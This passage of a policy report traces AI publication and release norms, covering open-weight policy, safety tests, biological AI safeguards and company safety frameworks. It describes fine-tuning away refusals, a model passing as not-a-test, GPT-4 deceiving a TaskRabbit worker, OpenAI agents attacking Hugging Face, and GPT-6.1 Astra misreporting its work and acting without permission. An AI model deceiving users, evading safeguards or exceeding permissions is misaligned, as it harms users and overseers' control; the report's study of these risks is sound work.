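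NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence of marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. This reasoning closely resembles that of Kapoor and colleagues and uses their term, "marginal risk". But NTIA also kept open the option of structured access, a remedy that the advocates had developed. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify even if it could predict exactly how well future models would perform. If nobody can quantify the risk, requiring evidence of it will tend to favour existing policy.

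NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and intervene if a risk crossed one. It paid particular attention to the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during this period, because once an open model has the ability, nobody can be sure of removing that model from circulation. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models the government should test before their weights became public. It acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

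The Trump administration has also declined to restrict American open models, but it has dropped the idea of testing them before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that on 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading companies a plan for voluntary government tests of advanced models that exempted open ones. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the tests cover closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Xinhua also reported that the government might later examine an open model if it made a leap in capability, but the model's weights would already be public by then.

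The government has been much stricter with closed models. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that had already published a model's weights could not obey such an order.

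Competition with China explains much of this tolerance. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, and recommended building an American alternative. The chairs also want to bar government agencies and contractors from using the Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, and the administration is considering whether to make companies disclose their use of them.

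Companies have divided according to their commercial interests. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and Microsoft and Palantir co-signed it. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that a sufficiently capable open model could help people use public information to develop biological weapons. Amodei co-wrote the 2018 report, so he had such concerns before he co-founded Anthropic, but his objection also suits the company's business.

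Other opponents of restriction make a practical argument. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* concedes that hackers could strip Chinese models of their safeguards, but argues that no government could enforce a ban and that it would be better to prepare for powerful models anyone can download. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* presents government restriction as more dangerous than the models. The practical argument is stronger against national bans than against a developer's own restraint, because restraint can at least delay a new ability if the developer is ahead.

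### Who publishes weights

Developers did not adopt a general norm of restraint. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had offered GPT-3 and GPT-4 only through an interface, released an open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss. Meta, whose Llama models had made it the most prominent American defender of openness, kept its flagship models closed in 2026 but published the weights of a separate model, Muse Glimmer.

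Meta's change would count as restraint only if the company made it out of fear of misuse, and a wish to protect commercial secrets could also explain it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that leading American companies do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

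Chinese companies now supply most of the leading open models, including Alibaba's Qwen series, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The French company Mistral has also published open models since 2023. The House committees regard China's releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If they are right, appeals to a shared norm among researchers are unlikely to change that strategy.

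### How far open models lag behind

Several groups now measure what NTIA called the runway. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

The lag is longer on some tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has consistently found that closed models lead in cybersecurity. It estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

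The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models and thought the gap between the US and China was growing. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied fully to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies,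 whose versions may work less well than the originals.

By these estimates, governments have roughly four to eight months between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. OpenAI chose a similar delay when it released GPT-2 in stages, but the current delay depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Advocates of restraint had also asked developers to assess a model's risks before publishing its weights, and OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in unusual depth. Google and Meta had tested earlier open models by measuring how often the models refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter.

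They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing power, able to retrain an existing model but not to build one as good from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

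In the first stage, refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero while the model kept its general abilities, which confirmed part of Seger and colleagues' case. Training in biology then raised its scores considerably, partly because it answered questions it had previously refused. But it still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Training in cybersecurity hardly helped, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

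OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese open models and concluded that releasing it would add little to what open models could already do. The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because the Chinese models had not received the same hostile training. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

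Wallace and colleagues also identified a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk alone, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release made an attack 5 per cent easier than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but ten together would make the attack 63 per cent easier. They therefore recommended considering absolute risk as well.

The study closely matches what Seger and colleagues had asked for two years earlier and applies the idea of marginal risk, but it cites neither their paper nor Kapoor and colleagues'. METR and SecureBio gave feedback on the study, a more direct sign of outside influence. The results helped OpenAI decide to release the model, so the study does not show whether the company would have withheld it after a bad result.

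### DeepSeek-R1 and its referees

DeepSeek's R1 also went through peer review, for a paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to do so. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made R1 sound human and added details about the model's training data and safety.

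The published work includes results on R1's general safety, on particular kinds of dangerous request, and on jailbreaking, the use of specially written prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that DeepSeek used both standard tests and its own, and found that open models were especially vulnerable to malicious attacks.

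Two of the referees welcomed the process and treated disclosure as an aid to safety. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, said that without a norm of sharing this kind of information, it would be very hard to tell whether such systems were dangerous. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so others could check and improve its methods.

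A critique summarised in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, however, objected to the limited safety tests, questioned the peer review, and called for independent audits and proper documentation of training data. The review also came too late to affect R1's release. The weights had been public for eight months, so the referees could improve only the paper's account of the model. AI conferences had the same difficulty with papers already on preprint servers.

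### Testing the open models of 2026

Governments have tested some of the leading Chinese models themselves, which allows a comparison with the two earlier cases.

| Model | Who assessed it | When | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, with outside tests by SecureBio | Before release | Abilities in biology and cybersecurity after hostile retraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, with referees for *Nature* | Paper published eight months after release | Responses to dangerous requests and jailbreaking |
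| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | After release | General abilities, including cybersecurity |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026, after release | Abilities in cybersecurity and whether safeguards blocked misuse |

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro less capable than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. An exaggerated score does not increase the risk of misuse, but it is a reason not to rely on a developer's account alone.

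The Kimi K3 results are more worrying. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models could get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also tested them on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

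| Result | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting known flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once given access. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block this work. The simulation had no active defenders, and it does not show that criminals have used the model this way. Still, the result weakens Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, at least for organisations that cannot afford good security.

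There is also evidence for the expected defensive benefits of open-weight models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used them to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents.

Even some supporters of open weights now want models assessed before release. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The proposal would make a test like OpenAI's a condition of release and have an independent evaluator judge the result instead of the developer, but it would apply only to American companies that accepted the terms.

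## Withheld data and controlled access in AI for biology

General-purpose models learn about biology mostly from text. Specialised biological models learn directly from genetic sequences or protein structures, and help scientists predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules. Developers of these specialised models can withhold weights, as other developers do, but they can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. They work in a field that had procedures for dual-use research long before it used AI.

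### Rules older than the models

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) lists the points at which an institution could traditionally stop a dangerous project. A funder could reject the proposal, a biosafety committee could examine the laboratory protocol, and a journal could refuse the manuscript. Export officials could inspect shipments, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders.

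A biological AI model may be hard to review because the worrying capability may lie in its weights or in a private dataset. Other research groups may also be using the model before anyone reviews it.

US rules on dangerous pathogens leave gaps in the control of genetic data and computer-based work. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, but Judd (2026) points out that it does not control access to their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases. In late July 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that the policy does not prohibit computer-based work unless that work involves an "entity of concern". Scientists do not agree on how to judge the danger of a virus that exists only as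 a model's design.

### The drug-discovery paper of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak at a 2021 conference about how others might misuse such software. The company's scientists had never considered the question. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they used their software to design poisons, and within hours it had produced designs for 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent.

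Sean Ekins's team made none of the molecules. Ekins, who runs the company, called the work "incredibly preliminary" because they had not studied whether anyone could manufacture the new molecules. The experiment therefore showed that the software could suggest poisons, but producing a weapon would take much more work.

Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina wrote up the result with two arms-control specialists for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had already planned to leave out many details. Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the journal and its reviewers asked for further redactions, even though the data and software were widely available. By contrast, ethics reviewers at AI conferences usually asked authors to add a paragraph about risk.

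The company also decided never to share the molecules. People emailed to ask for them, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but the paper also reached people who could act on it. The team briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

Urbina and his co-authors recommended offering models through an interface, with code and data available on request, and cited GPT-3's waiting list and usage controls as an example. They also wanted a hotline for reporting misuse, broader impact statements in funding applications, and more ethical training for students. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that good intentions and better training are not enough to govern such research, which also depends on the social setting in which scientists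 work.

### The protein designers' commitments

AI has made it much easier to design new proteins. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on the safety of this work, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Scientists, ethicists, publishers and White House officials took part. The discussions led to a public statement on 8 March 2024, Responsible Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024).

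More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at the launch. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reports 154 signatories a week later, and by 24 April 2025 there were 186. The signatories include David Baker, the institute's director, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design later in 2024.

The statement contains ten commitments. Some are very general, such as doing research for the benefit of society. Those that bear most directly on publication and risk assessment are more specific:

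- Signatories will evaluate their software and try to reduce any serious risk. The statement suggests doing this before release, and limiting the release if a risk remains.
- They will buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and will help to improve the screening.
- They will review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings.
- They will report concerning research practices.

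The rule about buying DNA is unusually concrete, because someone could check a laboratory's invoices to see whether it complied. The rule also reflects the signatories' view that DNA synthesis is the main checkpoint, since a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it.

The statement treats open publication as the default and allows restrictions only for "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". It adds that nobody should exaggerate security risks or use them "as an unjustified excuse to limit open science". The protein designers were mostly defending existing openness, whereas the 2018 report on malicious use had asked whether AI research should become less open.

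No one enforces the commitments, and each signatory decides how to carry them out. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* says that signatures do not imply an institution's endorsement. GeekWire reported at the time that the early signatories included no researchers from Google DeepMind, which makes the best-known protein model, AlphaFold. Two appear on the 2025 list. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article, welcomed the statement as "a crucial first step" and asked for governance to follow. In January 2025 a workshop of scientists and policy specialists built on the commitments by recommending actions. Its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, again concentrated on DNA screening.

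### What the developers of Evo 2 left out

Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute in California and its university partners, predicts the next "letter" in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of genetic code from every domain of life, but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants or fungi. They then released the model openly.

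"We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the developers, told Zimmer. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found the team's caution commendable because "they don't get any guidance from anywhere". The protein designers' commitments, which Hie had signed, do not fully explain his team's decision, because the first Evo model, announced in February 2024, already had a similar exclusion before the commitments appeared in March.

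Commercial secrecy explains the withheld data even less well. The Arc Institute released the weights, the code and the rest of the data, and kept back only what it considered dangerous.

Whether the exclusion works depends on who is using the model. The developers tested Evo 2 on the kinds of virus they had left out of its training data and found that it performed poorly, on some tasks no better than chance, according to ScienceBlog. Attempts to get harmful viral proteins out of it also failed. The exclusion protects against someone who simply downloads the model and prompts it, but it also makes Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses that might help medical researchers.

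But published tests on open biological models have found that further training can restore some of the ability a model loses when data is excluded. The Arc Institute showed how much further training can add when it trained its Evo model on a family of harmless viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 genomes its researchers then built, 16 produced working viruses. Those designs were close to natural ones, and it is not known whether the approach would succeed as often with other groups of viruses.

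The developers respond that they had a narrower aim, to keep the shared model itself from spreading a dangerous ability. The exclusion achieved that aim. Like the staged release of GPT-2, it mainly holds back less skilled users.

### How common safeguards are

In early 2025 Epoch AI found safeguards in only about 3 per cent of the more than 350 biological models it had catalogued. This is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these models do narrow tasks of little use to an attacker, and the count does not weight models by danger. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* records in more detail what the developers of individual tools have done about misuse. AlphaFold 3, for example, runs on a secure server and requires users to identify themselves, and its developers consulted experts and tested it for dual-use risks.

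The behaviour of developers who do not exclude data is perhaps more informative than the percentage. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model trained on viruses, first describes the restrictions on AlphaFold 3, Evo and ESM3-open. It then argues that its own model carries little risk, noting that only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two models whose training data included human pathogens. It argues that these are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not write new ones.

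Neither team had to cite Evo as a comparison. Both seem to have felt that they needed a reason to include such data, as one would expect if a norm were forming. The norm is still weak, because the developers decide for themselves whether their reasons are good enough, and there are only two examples here.

### Tiered access to the data behind a *Science* paper

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for anything dangerous. While preparing for the 2023 summit, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with Baker and a Microsoft colleague, Bruce Wittmann, to test whether AI could disguise a harmful protein well enough to pass these checks. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that nearly all of their disguised designs passed the screening at four companies.

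*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the researchers had kept the project confidential for two years. At a summit, the official in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council had held up their paper and suggested that they probably should not distribute it. While the project was confidential, a larger group, including screening companies, developed and installed improved screening software.

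Shevlane and Dafoe had doubted that this approach, borrowed from computer security, would carry over to AI. It worked here because there was something to patch and the defenders were a few identifiable companies. But the patch protects only those who install it, and Microsoft acknowledges in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) that most screening is still voluntary and uneven.

Other scientists need data and code to check a paper, but in this case the data could have helped someone evade the screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, therefore holds both. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant and the purpose are legitimate. Successful applicants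 sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

Access is divided into three tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle contains sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the software that could do the most harm. IBBIS can declassify material that is no longer sensitive, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before. Like the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021 for early access to language models, the system lets an outside body decide who gets access. It also solves a problem the Partnership on AI had identified, that researchers who withhold data may be unable to publish. The paper sets a precedent, but it doesn't show that journals will adopt the system more widely.

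### Proposals to grade data and tools

The tiers at IBBIS cover the results of a single study. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed a general system of five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen that spreads more easily. Most biological data would stay open, and scientists would need permission to use only the small part that is restricted.

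More than 100 researchers backed the effort after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they endorsed the framework, but the abstract of the *Science* article describes a less specific "entreaty" against misuse of these AI systems.

Controlled access could delay urgent research because permission takes time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia scientist who otherwise admired the proposal, asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed the new virus's data at once. A grading system would need a fast exception for emergencies, but impatient or dishonest applicants might also try to use that exception.

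Controlled access has not stopped science from flourishing in other areas. Judd gives the example of UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical data on 500,000 people. Researchers have to apply for access, and they have produced over 18,000 peer-reviewed papers from it. But UK Biobank could set its conditions from the beginning, whereas many sensitive genetic sequences are already public.

Other proposals would restrict access to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, proposes stricter access controls for riskier tools and gives criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate. Benjamin Trump and his co-authors suggest a temporary embargo when tests find a dangerous ability, so that DNA companies and public-health laboratories can prepare. They would require the developer to state in advance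 what would end the embargo, because it could otherwise become "a moat" that protects the company from competitors. They also warn that a developer who chooses only well-connected partners would shut out many of the people who respond to outbreaks.

OpenAI has begun something similar with Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives selected developers and government partners access to its life-science models. But no funder, journal or government is known to have adopted the five data levels. The NIH policy of July 2026 does not restrict most computer-based research. The White House's Genesis Mission adds to the pressure to make data available, because it aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets.

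### Biosecurity institutions and catastrophic-risk advocates

Most of the traceable influence in these cases came from people who already worked on weapons and disease. A Swiss defence laboratory prompted the 2022 paper, and a White House biosecurity official advised Horvitz's team to hold back its results. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose staff helped write the data-grading proposal, was founded in 1998, and NTI was founded in 2001. CSER and FHI are not known to have been directly involved in any of the four cases.

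The separation is less clear in funding and staff. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, has also made large grants to the Johns Hopkins center and to NTI. IBBIS grew out of NTI, and its first executive director, Piers Millett, was a research fellow at FHI. He had previously worked on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations for more than a decade, so his career does not prove that the ideas began at FHI.

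Ideas also moved in both directions between AI research and the life sciences. The 2018 report recommended that AI researchers learn from biologists' debates about dangerous experiments, and four years later Urbina's team recommended GPT-3's interface to chemists as a model for controlling access. The protein designers timed their summit to precede a government meeting on AI safety, which suggests that the wider alarm about AI affected when they acted. Their main safeguard, screening synthetic DNA, was one that biosecurity specialists already had.

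## Capability tests and company safety frameworks

Someone has to test a general-purpose AI model to catch a dangerous ability before release, because there is no obvious checkpoint like the one DNA synthesis provides for protein design. In 2021, CSER had little evidence that developers were assessing risks this way. By 2026, the leading companies had written policies that linked such tests to their decisions about training and release.

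### Capability and alignment

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the idea of testing AI models for their potential to cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers already tested their models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but very few tests dealt with harm this large.

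The paper divides the new tests into two kinds. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues list nine such abilities, including cyberattack, deception, help with weapons, and self-proliferation, which means escaping the developer's computers and running copies of itself elsewhere. Alignment evaluations examine whether a model would tend to use such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

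Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it was capable of causing extreme harm if misused or badly aligned. The developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very good evidence about the model's behaviour. A worrying enough result should delay a planned training run or pause one in progress.

Both kinds of test can mislead. Many months after GPT-3 was built, researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks when it reasoned step by step, so earlier tests would have underestimated it. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasts. A developer might also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for emissions tests. To prevent this, Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some tests private. They also warned that attackers could learn what was possible from published results, or a competitor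 could learn that it was falling behind.

The paper has 21 authors, 13 of whom worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The rest came from universities and non-profits, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. Shevlane and Dafoe had moved from Oxford to Google DeepMind. Shahar Avin of Cambridge and Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, had worked on the 2018 report on malicious use, which the new paper cites.

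The paper extended a practice that had just started, and company employees were among those asking their own companies to adopt it. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In one test, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

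### What the experts of 2023 agreed on

A survey from the same weeks shows how widely this group shared the expectation. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of these, 51 (55.4 per cent) replied. About half of them worked at AI companies and most of the rest at universities, think tanks and non-profits.

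Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, and none disagreed. The average response was 1.9 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits of models and internal reviews of research for possible harms before publication also had 98 per cent support. The 2018 report had suggested a similar review of research.

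Support was weaker for some measures that would burden a company more. It averaged only 0.4 for notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model, and 1.6 for pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities. On pausing, company employees averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but the sample was so small that this gap could be due to chance.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew, and that abstract wording had made it easier to agree. Respondents could support "risk assessment" without agreeing on what it should include or who should do it. Some of the survey's statements came from existing company practices. The survey is good evidence that a small, specialised community had stated a norm of assessing risks before release, but we can infer little from it about AI researchers in general.

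### The first company policies

ARC Evals, which later became the independent non-profit METR, turned the general idea into a type of company policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked for five things:

- **Limits:** which test results would show that it was unsafe to go on making models more capable.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needed to contain the danger.
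- **Evaluation:** how it would catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether it was prepared to pause if it could not improve its safeguards quickly.
- **Accountability:** how others could check that it had kept its promises, and how it would avoid rushed or secretive changes to the policy.

For example, suppose a model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer should not deploy the model, even internally, unless it can stop every user, including its own staff, from getting that help. If it cannot protect the model's weights from theft, it should also stop developing models with the same ability until its security improves.

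ARC Evals hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because if the tests were accurate, companies would stop when a danger appeared and otherwise continue. But the team warned that testing for catastrophic risks was a very new science. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not want governments to treat them as a substitute for regulation.

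Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, with four "AI Safety Levels", according to AISafety.info. Links on the forum LessWrong date the policy to 19 September 2023, about a week before ARC Evals published its proposal. ARC Evals had already been consulting several organisations by then, and LessWrong describes Anthropic's policy as a version of ARC Evals' proposal. The shared name and structure make this one of the clearest cases of a company adopting an outside idea. Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the thinking, had also co-written the May paper.

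ARC Evals predicted that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by May 2024, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. So far the norm had spread only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies whose employees had helped write the May 2023 paper.

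At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including Zhipu in China and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Companies that had no safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would explain when a risk became intolerable and how the company would keep risks below that point. If safeguards could not achieve this, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

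Less than eight months after ARC Evals proposed that companies promise to stop in extreme circumstances, companies on three continents had made that promise. The governments provided an audience and set a deadline, but they did not penalize companies for missing it.

### How OpenAI handled a Critical model

The best-documented example of a model crossing a threshold comes from OpenAI. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model High if the model could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and Critical if it could create new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development because they might cause harm before release.

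In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes computer code, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. About six months later OpenAI had evidence that a more capable model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI compared the situation to June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology and it had also strengthened safeguards in advance.

To be rated Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, given suitable tools and access, without a person guiding each step. This definition describes an ability, so a company has to judge whether its test results demonstrate it. OpenAI used public and private tests and asked experts for assessments, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which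 tests whether a model can develop working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, which is one reason Shevlane and colleagues had asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical abilities, and it acted before it was certain. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network connections and kept a significant number of Astra projects on hold until they met the new standard. It also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer.

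Automated monitoring looked for signs of trouble as a model worked and was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert warned of a serious security violation, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. The system added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored.

The framework was only one cause of these changes. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI tightened security immediately afterwards. But one change clearly followed from the threshold. The monitoring rule had covered training and tests in which advanced models used tools, and after 7 August OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. The July accident involved another model, so it would not by itself explain why Astra needed stricter treatment.

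On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first determination, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Reaching the framework's highest level led to more safeguards and a short delay but did not prevent release.

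OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use the most powerful cybersecurity functions. OpenAI admitted that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to protect themselves (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

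In November OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built specifically to find and exploit flaws. It rated this model Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. The 2018 report had suggested this kind of selective sharing. Such restrictions also suit a company that sells security services, but they specifically withhold the most dangerous functions, as one would expect if the company were worried about misuse.

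### The model that OpenAI did not release

At the end of September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview.

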